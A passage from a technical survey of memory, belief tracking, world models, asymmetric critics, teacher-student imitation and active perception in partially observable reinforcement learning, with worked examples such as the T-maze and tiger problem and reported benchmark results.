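where $u_t$ comes from the current input and $\lambda$ is a number, usually complex, of size less than 1. State-space models, a family of networks that take their name from control theory, use linear recurrences of the same kind. The training signal shrinks by exactly $\lambda$ per step, so a designer can give the network a long memory simply by starting $\lambda$ close to 1. With $\lambda=0.999$, 22 per cent of an input remains after 1,500 steps. Because $x_t$ is a weighted sum, a computer can also calculate all the steps of a long sequence in parallel during training, which it cannot do for an LSTM.

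Bakker's T-maze shows why such a simple rule can be enough. Let $u_t$ be the first digit minus the third. It is +1 for the sign 110, −1 for 011, and 0 in the corridor and at the junction. At the junction the unit contains $+\lambda^N$ or $-\lambda^N$, and the agent only has to check whether it is positive.

In the noisy version, the random digits would add up to more than the sign over 50 steps. The agent can avoid this by first passing the digits $d_1, d_2, d_3$ through an ordinary nonlinear layer:

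$$u_t = \max(0,\,d_1+d_2-1) - \max(0,\,d_3+d_2-1)$$

In the corridor, the middle digit is 0, so $u_t$ is 0 whatever the random digits are. In full networks, the nonlinear layers around the linear recurrence compute signals like $u_t$.

Linear memory can also approximate an ideal agent's belief. In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger on one side multiplies the odds that it is there by 5.7, so each reading moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by 1.73. Adding up these changes is a linear recurrence with $\lambda=1$. If the tiger might move quietly between readings, a $\lambda$ below 1 would reduce the weight of old evidence. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a theory along these lines, connecting linear recurrent networks with an existing algorithm for tracking a slowly changing state. The match is not exact in general,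 because when the agent moves between places, its belief update adds the probabilities of different routes, and the logarithm of that sum is not a linear function of the logarithms of its terms.

Lu and colleagues found that the LRU matched the transformer on the Passive T-maze, beat it on a harder memory task, and did much better than the LSTM on both. They concede that they cannot guarantee that an LRU can recognize regular languages. For PARITY, a linear unit can count the turns, but the later layers must then tell whether the total is even or odd, which gets harder as the total grows.

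### Can an untrained memory work?

The T-maze also suggests that an agent may not need to train its recurrent network at all. Suppose an LRU unit has random input weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ for the three digits. The corridor adds the same amount to the unit after either sign, so at the junction the two cases differ by $\lambda^N(w_1-w_3)$, which is almost never zero. The layers that read the memory can learn which value means north if this difference has not shrunk too much.

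Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested this idea with GRUs and LRUs, two of the strongest memory architectures in recent comparisons. They fixed the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the other layers, which cut the number of trained parameters by 47 to 70 per cent. The frozen networks recalled information over hundreds of steps. They did about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, including some with image input, and slightly worse on a few.

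Their result complicates the comparison of architectures. If a random recurrent network does nearly as well as a trained one, a high score on a memory task is weak evidence that the agent has learned what to remember. It may only have learned to use what an untrained memory happened to retain. However, Wang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks could not learn three tasks. Two required counting and the third accumulating evidence, so in all three the agent had to combine many observations instead of recalling one.

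## Can an agent learn a better memory from predictions or from hidden information?

Reward gives an agent little information about what to remember. In the T-maze, the agent gets one informative reward at the end of each trip, and the network must learn from it that a sign seen dozens of steps earlier mattered. Two other signals carry more information. The agent can predict its own later observations, which gives it something to learn from at every step. If it trains in a simulator, the simulator can also supply the hidden state during training, although the agent will have to do without it afterwards.

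### Learning a model of the hidden states

In Chrisman's 1992 system, the agent learns a predictive model alongside its policy and uses it to keep track of things it cannot always see. The agent estimates how likely it is to move between the model's hidden states and what it is likely to see in each. It then updates a belief over those states, treating its estimates as the true probabilities.

Suppose the robot facing the bare wall came from the charger on 70 per cent of its visits, and now turns back. A model with a single state for the wall must always assign the charger a probability of 0.7. Its error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the robot then saw, averages 0.61. A model with two wall states, one for each direction the robot can arrive from, has an error of 0. The robot can therefore discover the distinction by turning round, even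 if it has never earned any reward at the charger.

The weakness of this approach is that the agent also learns details that don't affect reward, such as the red truck's colour in the driving task.

### State as a set of predictions

Nobody ever observes a hidden state, so an agent cannot check directly whether its hidden states are the right ones. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed predictive state representations, which replace hidden states with predictions that the agent can check. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, $t = a_1o_1\dots a_ko_k$. Its prediction is the probability that the observations will occur if the agent takes the actions:

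$$p(t \mid h) = \Pr(o_1,\dots,o_k \mid h, a_1,\dots,a_k)$$

The agent's state is a list of predictions for a few core tests, chosen so that a weighted sum of these predictions gives the prediction for any other test. Littman and colleagues proved that a POMDP with $n$ states never needs more than $n$ core tests.

In the tiger problem, one prediction is enough. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent will hear the tiger on the left if it listens now. Listening gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time, so the probability of hearing the tiger on the right and then on the left is $0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.1275$, wherever the tiger is. It follows that

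$$q \leftarrow 1 - \frac{0.1275}{q} \ \text{ after hearing left}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{0.1275}{1-q} \ \text{ after hearing right}$$

One reading on the left raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.745, and a second raises it to 0.829, at which point the best plan is to open the right-hand door. These rules don't use the tiger's location, but $q$ determines the belief exactly, so the agent loses no information by tracking $q$ instead of the belief.

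Finding good core tests is the hard part. In the corridor with a sign, only a test that covers the whole walk, the turn and the reward (counted as an observation) can distinguish the two cases. An agent that predicts only one step ahead gains nothing from remembering the sign while it is in the corridor.

### Training a belief and a policy together

Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, combined a learned model with a particle filter. The agent's belief is a set of $K$ particles. Each has a recurrent memory $h^k$, a random part $z^k$ and a weight $w^k$. At every step, the agent redraws the particles in proportion to their weights, and an encoder network proposes a new $z^k$ for each after looking at the new observation $o$. The new weight is

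$$w^k = \frac{p(z^k \mid h^k,a)\;p(o \mid h^k,z^k,a)}{q(z^k \mid h^k,a,o)}$$

The numerator multiplies the model's probability of $z^k$, computed without the observation, by the probability of the observation given $z^k$. The denominator corrects for the encoder having already used the observation. Finally, the recurrent network updates $h^k$.

The average weight estimates the probability the model gave the observation, so the agent trains the model by raising the logarithm of that average. It adds this objective to the usual actor-critic losses, and both train the same networks. The actor-critic losses push the model towards details that matter for the task, whereas Chrisman's agent had no way to focus its model on those details.

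Igl and colleagues tested this on flickering Atari games, as Hausknecht and Stone had, using a single frame as input. They compared a belief-based agent using 15 particles with an agent whose recurrent network was trained on reward alone. The belief-based agent did significantly better on five of ten games and narrowly worse on one. It scored 18.17 against 6.33 on Pong and 6,602 against 5,150 on Chopper Command, but there was little difference on Ms. Pac-Man and Asteroids.

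Their follow-up tests on Chopper Command suggest that the gain came from the prediction objective, from letting the reward losses adjust the encoder, and from using more than one particle for the belief, since the score fell when they removed any one of these. Training on very short sequences hurt the ordinary recurrent agent more than theirs. Igl and colleagues see this as a sign that their agent updates a belief step by step, while the recurrent one relies on recalling past frames.

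### How Dreamer learns a world model

A world model is a learned simulator that an agent can use for practice. The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer line, whose third version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. At each step the model computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

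Here $h_t$ is a recurrent memory, $z_t$ is a compressed code for the current image, and $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of that code from $h_t$ alone. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state, the model's internal description of the situation. Other networks use it to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

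The first term penalizes errors in the predicted image, reward and continuation signal. The second trains the guess $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ to match the code $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ that the model computes after seeing the image. The third trains the code to match the guess, which makes the codes easier to guess. The second and third terms measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

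The second term builds memory. When the agent turns back towards a room it has already seen, $h_t$ can predict the next image only if it has kept what was in the room. The first term contributes less to memory because the model reconstructs the image from a code that already contains it.

This pressure is limited because Hafner and colleagues switch off the second and third terms whenever the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training concentrates on the first term. Being unable to predict which of two equally likely cases will occur adds only 0.69 nats. If the agent passes the sign again and nothing else in the image is uncertain, these terms don't train the network to remember which sign it was. It then has to learn this from the reward predictor.

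Dreamer trains its policy on imagined experience. From each stored situation, its model generates about 15 steps of latent states, and the actor and critic learn from these without any images. The policy can therefore use only what the latent state has retained.

### What the latent state holds about unseen things

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats memory as part of estimating the state, so a good latent state would approximate the belief. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) built the Memory Maze to measure how close Dreamer comes to this. The agent sees a first-person view of a randomly generated maze with several coloured objects, and the colour of the image's border shows which object to touch next. Each correct touch earns a reward of 1 and sets a new target. The layout stays fixed for the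 whole episode, so an agent that remembers the maze can walk straight to each target instead of searching again.

They trained an earlier version of Dreamer for 100 million steps and compared it with IMPALA, an agent without a world model. One human player recorded ten episodes in each size of maze.

| Average score | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, with the map known | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
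| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, memory reset for each training sequence | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, memory carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, also trained on object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

Dreamer beat the human in the smallest maze but did far worse in the largest, where even IMPALA scored three times as much as Dreamer. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that IMPALA remembers only what helps it earn reward, while Dreamer's memory fills up with everything that helps it predict the next image.

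They also tested directly what the memory held. After training a world model on recorded walks, they froze it and trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the maze from the latent state. In the 9×9 maze, the probe got 94.0 per cent of the wall map right, compared with 84.1 per cent for a probe on a model without memory and 80.8 per cent for guessing the average layout. In the 15×15 maze, the three figures were 80.5, 78.7 and 78.3, so the latent state held almost nothing about walls out of view. It held some information about the objects, as the squared error in their positions was 33.8, against 56.2 without memory. A recurrent network trained directly on the hidden positions reduced that error to 9.2. This kind of network can therefore store much of the missing information, but learning to predict images was not enough to make the world model store it.

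The last row of the table shows how much that information helps the agent. Pasukonis and colleagues added the positions of the objects, seen or unseen, as a training target for the world model. The agent still saw only images when it acted, but its score in the 13×13 maze rose from 21.4 to 37.3.

Later, *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduced Recall to Imagine (R2I), a Dreamer-style agent with a linear recurrent memory, which became the strongest agent on the benchmark. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) shows that when DreamerV3 returns to its starting point, it can predict a scene that contradicts what it saw earlier. The paper proposes an agent that starts each episode with its trained weights, stores what it sees, and keeps training both its world model and its policy during the episode.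 Half of each training batch comes from the current episode and half from old experience, which prevents overfitting. The agent therefore stores its memory of the maze partly in its weights instead of only in its recurrent state.

In a two-dimensional version of the maze with a 3×3 view, this extra training raised R2I's score on the 15×15 map from 171.6 to 244.3, and DreamerV3's from 46.2 to 185.0. The human average was 201.0. The training changed little where an agent was already close to the best possible score. In the three-dimensional maze, the extra training led to a new record, and by the end of a 4,000-step episode in the largest maze R2I was collecting 53.7 per cent more reward per step than without it. The drawback is that the agent has to run gradient updates while it acts.

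Walls and objects in these mazes stay where they are, which makes them easier to remember than moving objects. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) studied FloWM, a world model that stores a top-down grid of learned features and shifts copies of it at five built-in velocities. FloWM received 70 frames of coloured blocks sliding around a room, then predicted 70 more steps from the agent's actions alone. A probe that read one cell at a time found 66 per cent of the out-of-view blocks in exactly the right cell. A probe that read the whole grid found 89 per cent, but it had more than half as many parameters as FloWM, so it may have computed part of the answer instead of reading it from the grid.

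When blocks moved diagonally, which none of the five velocities covers, FloWM found 11 per cent of those out of view, even after further training. A simple tracker that stored each block's position and velocity as numbers found 93 per cent, but it had the advantage of receiving the blocks' positions from the simulator, while FloWM worked from pixels. The tracker also failed when blocks moved faster than its settings allowed, finding 5 per cent of them. Both memories failed when hidden motion broke their built-in assumptions.

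A model can predict video well without forming any expectation about hidden objects. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes tests of V-JEPA 2, a large video model, on filmed impossible events in which an object leaves a closed hand. The model's prediction error followed the amount of motion in the clip and never the moment that people rated as surprising.

### Giving the critic the hidden state

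Training on object positions worked in the Memory Maze because the simulator supplied them. The most common way to use such hidden information is the asymmetric actor-critic. The actor chooses actions from the agent's history, while the critic also receives the true state. The critic is used only to evaluate the actor's choices during training, so the trained agent needs neither the critic nor the true state.

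In 2018, Pinto and colleagues used this idea for robots that learn from images, with a critic that received only the state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that such a critic can mislead the actor. The state determines how the world will change next, but the agent's next action also depends on what it has seen. A critic that receives only the state can't distinguish an agent that knows something from one that doesn't, which is another form of aliasing.

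A simplified tiger game from Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, makes the damage easy to calculate. Opening the correct door pays 1, opening the tiger's door pays 0, and listening costs 0.1 and reveals where the tiger is. Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and the agent already opens the correct one after listening. On its first move it listens with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise guesses. Its average return is

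$$0.9\,\varepsilon + 0.5\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0.5 + 0.4\,\varepsilon$$

A state-only critic that bootstraps learns this same value $V$ for both positions of the tiger. Listening does not move the tiger, so the critic gives the situation the same value before and after, and the actor sees only the cost:

$$\text{listen: } -0.1 + V - V = -0.1, \qquad \text{guess: } 0.5 - V = -0.4\,\varepsilon$$

If the agent listens less than a quarter of the time, guessing looks better and the agent gradually stops listening, even though listening first is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5.

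Baisero and Amato's solution is to give the critic both the history and the state. Its value is then 1 once the agent has heard the tiger and $0.5+0.4\varepsilon$ before. Listening now scores $0.4-0.4\varepsilon$ against $-0.4\varepsilon$ for guessing, which is the correct difference of 0.4 whatever $\varepsilon$ is. They prove that this works in general, because the average of the new value over the states that the history allows is exactly the value the actor needs:

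$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(h,s)\big]$$

They also prove that the value of a state alone is not well defined for most agents with memory, because it depends on which histories tend to accompany the state, and those change during an episode. A state-only critic is safe if each observation determines the state and the agent acts only on its current observation, as in Pinto and colleagues' experiments, where every image showed the whole workspace.

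Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require the agent to gather or remember information, with 20 runs each. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent must visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven. Only the agent whose critic received both history and state learned to do this. The agent with the state-only critic did well on one of the eight tasks. On the others, it failed, settled on a poor policy or, in one case, learned something useful and then lost it.

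It is less obvious why the state helps at all, since the history already determines the value the actor needs. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state acts as a ready-made feature, which saves the critic from learning to summarise a long history. Any state drawn from the agent's belief might work as well as the true one.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* gives a more precise account for agents whose memory follows a fixed rule. It bounds the critic's error after a limited amount of training. If the critic sees only the agent's memory, the bound contains a term for aliasing:

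$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{km}\,\lVert \hat b_{km} - b_{km}\rVert_{\text{TV}}\Big]\Big\rVert$$

Here $b$ is the belief given the full history, $\hat b$ is the belief given only what the agent has in memory, and $m$ is the number of steps before the critic bootstraps. The inner distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between $b$ and $\hat b$. In Whitehead and Ballard's chain, a memoryless agent at the ambiguous observation gives each of the two states a probability of one half, while the full history identifies the state exactly, so the distance is one half. If the critic also receives the state, the whole term disappears. The critic's other errors have the same form whether or not it receives the state.

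When the critic sees the hidden state, the true advantage of an action depends on information the policy lacks, so the policy update may fit that advantage less well. The proof also assumes linear value functions and a fixed memory, but in practice a recurrent agent has to learn its memory at the same time. The actor does not learn what to remember just from having a better critic. In Li and colleagues' experiments, giving the critic the state helped much less on card and board games that require memory than on simulated robots with noisy sensors.

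### Imitating a teacher that sees everything

Teacher-student training uses the hidden state more directly. A teacher first learns the task with the full state as input, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. A student with the real sensors then learns to imitate the teacher's actions. The student gets a correct example at every step, so it doesn't have to learn what to do by trial and error.

This works well when the student's own history reveals what the teacher knows. In 2021, Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a version of this method called Rapid Motor Adaptation. In simulation, the walking policy received a compressed encoding of facts such as the ground's friction and the robot's load. A second network then learned to estimate that encoding from the robot's last half-second of movement. On the real robot, with no further training, the policy crossed sand, mud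 and tall grass without failure. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent. The robot could sense how slippery the ground was just by walking, because friction affected how much its feet slipped.

In the tiger game, the student needs to listen before choosing a door, but the teacher never listens because it knows where the tiger is and opens the correct door immediately. Li and colleagues point out that the student sees the teacher open each door half the time, and nothing in the student's own observations explains the choice. The student learns to open a door at random and earns 0.5, although listening first would earn 0.9. More examples from the teacher do not help, because none of them includes listening.

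Imitation can fail even when the agent has no way to gather information. In a second version of the game, the agent cannot listen, and the reward for opening the correct door is 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one. A student that copies the teacher again opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. The teacher's actions show which door was correct, but not how large the reward was. The QMDP shortcut, which averages action values over the belief, would solve both versions because it gives the highest value to listening in the first (0.9) and to the left door in the second (1).

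Limited fields of view produce the same gap. In an example from *RAIL* (2026), the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells of a grid, so it can move towards the goal without turning. The student sees only ahead and has to turn to look, which the teacher never demonstrates. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that answers questions about images. Its teacher received the relevant part of the picture already cropped, so imitation taught the student how to answer from a crop but not when or where to crop. The student then used its cropping tool less than before.

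### Keeping the teacher within the student's reach

*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the usual fix as letting the student continue with ordinary reinforcement learning after it has imitated the teacher. Other methods combine imitation and reinforcement learning from the start, and rely on reward wherever the student cannot follow the teacher. Li and colleagues found that one of these, ADVISOR, reduced to plain PPO on a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities. It had classified the teacher as impossible to imitate, so training the teacher was wasted effort.

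Another approach is to restrict the teacher. *RAIL* and the 2026 alignment paper train a representation that contains only what teacher and student can both recover, and the teacher has to act on that representation. This teacher may do worse than one with full information, but the student can copy it.

Li and colleagues' Guided Policy Optimization trains the teacher and learner together. The teacher, called the guider, collects experience and improves its policy by reinforcement learning with the full state. The learner then imitates it. Before the next round, the method resets the guider's policy to match the learner's, so the guider can never get far ahead.

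The simplified tiger game shows why this recovers listening. Suppose both policies currently earn $v$ on average, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and already use the hint correctly after listening. When the tiger is on the right, the guider's update is $1-v$ for the left door, $-v$ for the right door and $0.9-v$ for listening. When the tiger is on the left, the values for the two doors swap. The learner cannot tell the cases apart, so it learns from the average, which is $0.5-v$ for each door and $0.9-v$ for listening, and becomes more likely to listen in every round. A teacher trained separately would have learned to ignore listening before the student began training.

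Li and colleagues prove that the ideal form of the procedure updates the learner as direct reinforcement learning would. Its advantage is that the guider, which has full information, does the noisy learning from reward, while the learner has the easier task of imitating the guider. The procedure found the best policy on both tiger games.

They then tested it on simulated robots with hidden joint velocities and added noise. Methods that relied on a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the robots and worsened rapidly as the noise increased. The guided versions did best overall, ahead of PPO with a critic that received the full state, and the ranking was generally the same on 15 memory tasks.

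On the memory tasks, the guider receives the facts the learner should remember, so the learner can follow it if its own memory is good enough. On the hardest counting task, the learner's recurrent network could not retain the key information, and both guided versions did worse than ordinary PPO. Letting the guider get further ahead helped on the easier version of this task but hurt on the hard one, because the learner could no longer catch up.

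## How can an agent learn where to look?

Memory helps an agent only with what it has already seen. An agent that can turn its camera or step to one side can also change what it sees next, which researchers call active perception. This differs from attention over memory, although both are often called "attention". If an agent in a T-maze passes the sign with its camera pointing the other way, it has no stored view of the sign for attention over memory to retrieve.

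A movable view also creates aliasing. When two piles look the same to Whitehead and Ballard's blocks agent, it may be able to tell them apart by moving a marker, but only if it knows which blocks matter. Whitehead and Ballard describe this as a dilemma, because the agent needs an accurate view of the relevant objects to learn the task, but can't tell which objects are relevant until it knows how to solve the task.

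### The lion algorithm

Whitehead and Ballard's answer was a version of Q-learning that learns what to do and where to look at the same time. The blocks agent has eight physical actions, which move blocks or the marker that guides its hand, and six perceptual actions, which move a second marker and change only what the agent sees. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The agent takes four perceptual actions and lists the internal states it passes through, including the one it started in. These are up to five views of the same unchanged pile.
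2. It takes the highest value among these views as the value of the current situation.
3. It compares the Q-values of all eight physical actions in all the views and picks the action with the highest one. One time in ten, it picks a physical action at random instead.
4. The view with the highest Q-value for the chosen action becomes the "lion", because it takes the lion's share of the credit or blame for what happens.
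5. The agent carries out the action, looks around again, and compares the lion's Q-value with the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation. If the lion promised too much, the agent resets that Q-value to 0. Otherwise it makes an ordinary Q-learning update. The other views get a smaller update in proportion to the lion's error.

The agent also learns a Q-value for each perceptual action, updating that Q-value towards the value of the resulting view. Ambiguous views end up with low values, so the agent learns to move its marker to views it can rely on.

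The chain of eight states shows why an overestimated value is a sign of ambiguity. Suppose the agent could also look down at a numbered floor tile, which would distinguish $s_2$ from $s_5$. Whenever the ambiguous view $x$ is the lion in $s_5$, its value rises towards 4000. Eventually $x$ is also the lion in $s_2$, where going right is worth only 2048, so the agent resets the value of $x$ to 0. The tile view of $s_2$ always leads to the same outcome, so its value rises to 2048 without exceeding it. Once the tile views are the lions in both states, their errors are 0, so the agent stops raising the value of $x$ and the false peak disappears.

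Whitehead and Ballard first tried a milder method, which subtracts the variance of a view's returns from their average. It did poorly on the blocks task. If an agent visits one of two look-alike states much more often than the other, the returns it sees vary little, so a badly ambiguous view can keep a high value.

### Learning to pick up the green block

The lion algorithm was tested on random piles of four blocks, one of them green. The agent received a reward of 5000 for picking up the green block, which could have up to three others on top of it, and gave up after 30 physical actions. It had to learn to keep its attention marker on the green block, because the marker then shows how many blocks are still on top. With the marker on any other block, a pile whose green block is clear can look the same as one whose green block is still covered.

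Each run had 1,000 trials. The agent's average over 200 runs started near the maximum of 30 actions per trial and settled at just under 12, about 25 per cent more than optimal. Part of the excess came from random actions, which the agent never stopped taking. It also sometimes failed to find a reliable view in only four looks.

The agent learned the easy piles first, improving immediately on piles with nothing on top of the green block, after 10 to 20 trials on piles with one block to remove, and after 70 to 80 trials on piles with three. Learning in this order lets it escape the dilemma. The agent can solve a pile with an exposed green block by luck, learn from this that the green block matters, and use that knowledge on a slightly harder pile. Giving up after 30 actions keeps it from spending most of its time on piles it cannot solve yet.

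By the end, the agent failed on about 10 per cent of the hardest piles, but its values never fully settled. After 1,000 trials, the lion's value was still too high about 5 per cent of the time in the easiest states and about 45 per cent in the hardest. Resetting the value of one situation lowers it, which leaves the values of the states leading up to it too high, so those are reset as well and the resets spread backwards.

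### Why it needs a deterministic world and no memory

The algorithm treats any result worse than its estimate as a sign that the view is ambiguous, which is correct only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose a grasp fails one time in ten and leaves the pile unchanged. The right value for grasping a clear green block is then a little under 5000. After a failed grasp, the agent gets no reward and is back where it started, which is worth at most 80 per cent of that value. The algorithm therefore marks the view as ambiguous and resets a nearly correct value to 0. Whitehead and Ballard suggested tolerating small or occasional overestimates, or resetting to 95 per cent of the lower estimate instead of 0, but they had not tested these changes and did not know how to handle random worlds in general.

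The algorithm also needs at least one currently available view that determines the right action. Their example of a task without such a view is driving a bus, where the driver hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop. In the corridor with a sign, nothing the agent can look at from the junction shows which way to turn. The agent's value estimate for every view there is too high in one of the two cases, so it suppresses them all. U-Tree does not have this limit, because it treats looking as an ordinary action and keeps a memory.

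### Why looking is hard to learn

An agent with a model can calculate the value of information before it looks, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover that value, and the reward for looking comes only after it can use what it saw.

In a T-maze where the agent has to turn its head to read the sign, let $\ell$ be the probability that it looks and $c$ the cost of looking. After looking, it turns the right way with probability $(1+u)/2$, so $u=0$ means that it ignores the sign and $u=1$ that it always obeys. With the usual rewards of 4 and −0.1, and no discounting, its average return is

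$$1.95 + 2.05\,\ell u - c\,\ell$$

Looking slightly more often changes this at a rate of $2.05\,u - c$, and using the sign slightly better changes it at a rate of $2.05\,\ell$. An agent that does not yet use the sign gains nothing by looking, and if looking carries a penalty, it learns to stop. With $c=0.1$, looking is worthwhile only if the agent already follows the sign more than about 52 per cent of the time. But an agent that looks on one trip in a hundred gets only a hundredth of the signal for learning to follow the sign that it would get by always looking. Each skill is worth learning only if the agent already has some of the other, as with memory bits that an agent must learn both to write and to read.

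The more successful methods usually avoid this problem by teaching one of the two skills separately, or by rewarding the agent for looking before it earns any reward from the task.

### Learning to glimpse

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes an early neural network that learned where to look within a single image. The network is recurrent and receives a small window of the image at each step, sharp in the middle and, in some versions, surrounded by blurrier patches that cover more of the image. It adds each new glimpse to its memory and samples the next location from a learned distribution. After a set number of glimpses, it classifies the digit in the image.

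Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so they trained the choice of location by reinforcement learning, with a rule called REINFORCE. Over $M$ trials it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_t^i \mid h_t^i)\,(R_t^i - b_t)$$

where $l_t$ is the location, $h_t$ the history, $R_t$ the reward still to come and $b_t$ the reward the network expected. If a trial goes better than expected, every look in it becomes more likely, including the useless ones, so the rule needs many trials to sort them out. The part of the network that names the digit learned from the correct labels instead. It could therefore learn to use glimpses while their locations were still nearly random, which in the T-maze formula amounts to raising $u$ without waiting for $\ell$.

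On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with a window of 8 by 8, one random glimpse gave an error rate of 42.85 per cent. With six glimpses the error fell to 1.29 per cent, about the same as for an ordinary network that saw the whole digit (1.35 per cent). The glimpsing network had a clear advantage on larger images of 100 by 100 pixels containing fragments of other digits. Its error with eight glimpses was 10.83 per cent, against 16.51 per cent for a convolutional network of similar size, because it could avoid looking at the fragments.

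Mnih and colleagues also trained the network to play Catch, in which a one-pixel ball falls down a 24 by 24 screen and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The network received no labels, only a reward of 1 for each catch. After 20 million frames, the best agent caught the ball about 85 per cent of the time and had learned to track it with its gaze near the bottom of the screen, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

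### Separate policies for moving and looking

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, gave an agent two policies that share one image encoder. A motor policy chooses how to act and a sensory policy chooses what to see next. In their version of DQN, the value of a joint choice is the sum of the two parts:

$$Q(o, a^s, a^o) = Q^s(o,a^s) + Q^o(o,a^o)$$

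In a game with 18 joystick actions and 16 possible views, the network then has to learn 34 values for each observation instead of 288.

They link the policies with a second reward. A separate network sees two successive views and guesses which motor action the agent took between them. If $p$ is the probability it gave to the real action, both policies receive

$$r = r^{\text{env}} - \beta\,(1-p)$$

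where $r^{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the task and $\beta$ is set to the average task reward per step, so that neither term swamps the other. If the agent's game character is out of view, the two images give little clue to its movement and the penalty is large. The sensory policy therefore gets feedback at every step, long before the agent is good enough at the game for its gaze to affect the score.

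They tested this on 26 Atari games with a movable window on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. A score of 1 matches a DQN agent that sees the whole screen, after one million training steps. With a 50 by 50 window, which covers about a third of the screen, the agent scored 0.805. It scored 0.421 without the second reward and 0.367 with a randomly placed window. Leaving out the scaling by $\beta$ lowered the score almost as much as leaving out the second reward (0.423). With a 30 by 30 window, separate policies for the two kinds of action scored 0.810, while a single policy for both scored 0.222.

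When the agent also received a blurred image of the rest of the screen, it slightly outscored the full-view agent overall. With the largest window, it did better in 13 of the 26 games. Shang and Ryoo take this to suggest that choosing a view can filter out distractions. The advantage may not last, since with five million steps the full-view agent reached 4.1 and agents that saw only the window still learned more slowly.

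In a simulated robot workshop, the agent controlled a camera that could move and turn in three dimensions. The table shows the version that aligns recent images in space before combining them in a recurrent memory.

| Task | Separate policies | One policy for arm and camera | Best of four preset views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 74.1 | 12.4 | 49.4 |
| Opening a door | 291.0 | 22.8 | 240.6 |
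| Fitting a nut | 65.2 | 8.4 | 102.9 |
| Lifting a block | 87.5 | 10.7 | 233.9 |
| Stacking blocks | 32.4 | 0.5 | 73.0 |

Learning two policies worked much better than learning one, but the results against the preset views were mixed. A version with a simpler memory did reach 108.6 on the nut task, but for lifting and stacking, a camera fixed to the robot's hand scored more than twice as high as any learned camera with both policies and the memory. An agent that looks elsewhere has to remember what it was looking at before, and removing the memory lowered the score on every task.

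Under the second reward, a camera that always watches the robot's own hand would incur almost no penalty and might never turn to a sign on the wall. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge that the reward concerns only the agent's own movements and suggest adding one for new information. They also assume that the agent can look in any direction at every step without penalty and without disturbing its movements, which is seldom true of a robot. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reports that designers of agents that keep learning have rarely built in existing methods for active sensing and usually take the agent's view as given.

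### Rewarding the eye for helping the hand

Robots learn slowly by trial and error, so recent systems start from recordings of a person steering the robot. These recordings show what the hand should do but not where the eye should look. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) recorded the scene around the arm with a 360-degree camera, so that a program could produce the view in any direction. A hand network learns to copy the person's movements from what the eye sees, while an eye network learns by reinforcement learning. At every step, the eye network gets a higher reward the closer the hand's predicted path is to the person's. It is therefore rewarded for a useful look immediately, without waiting for the task to succeed.

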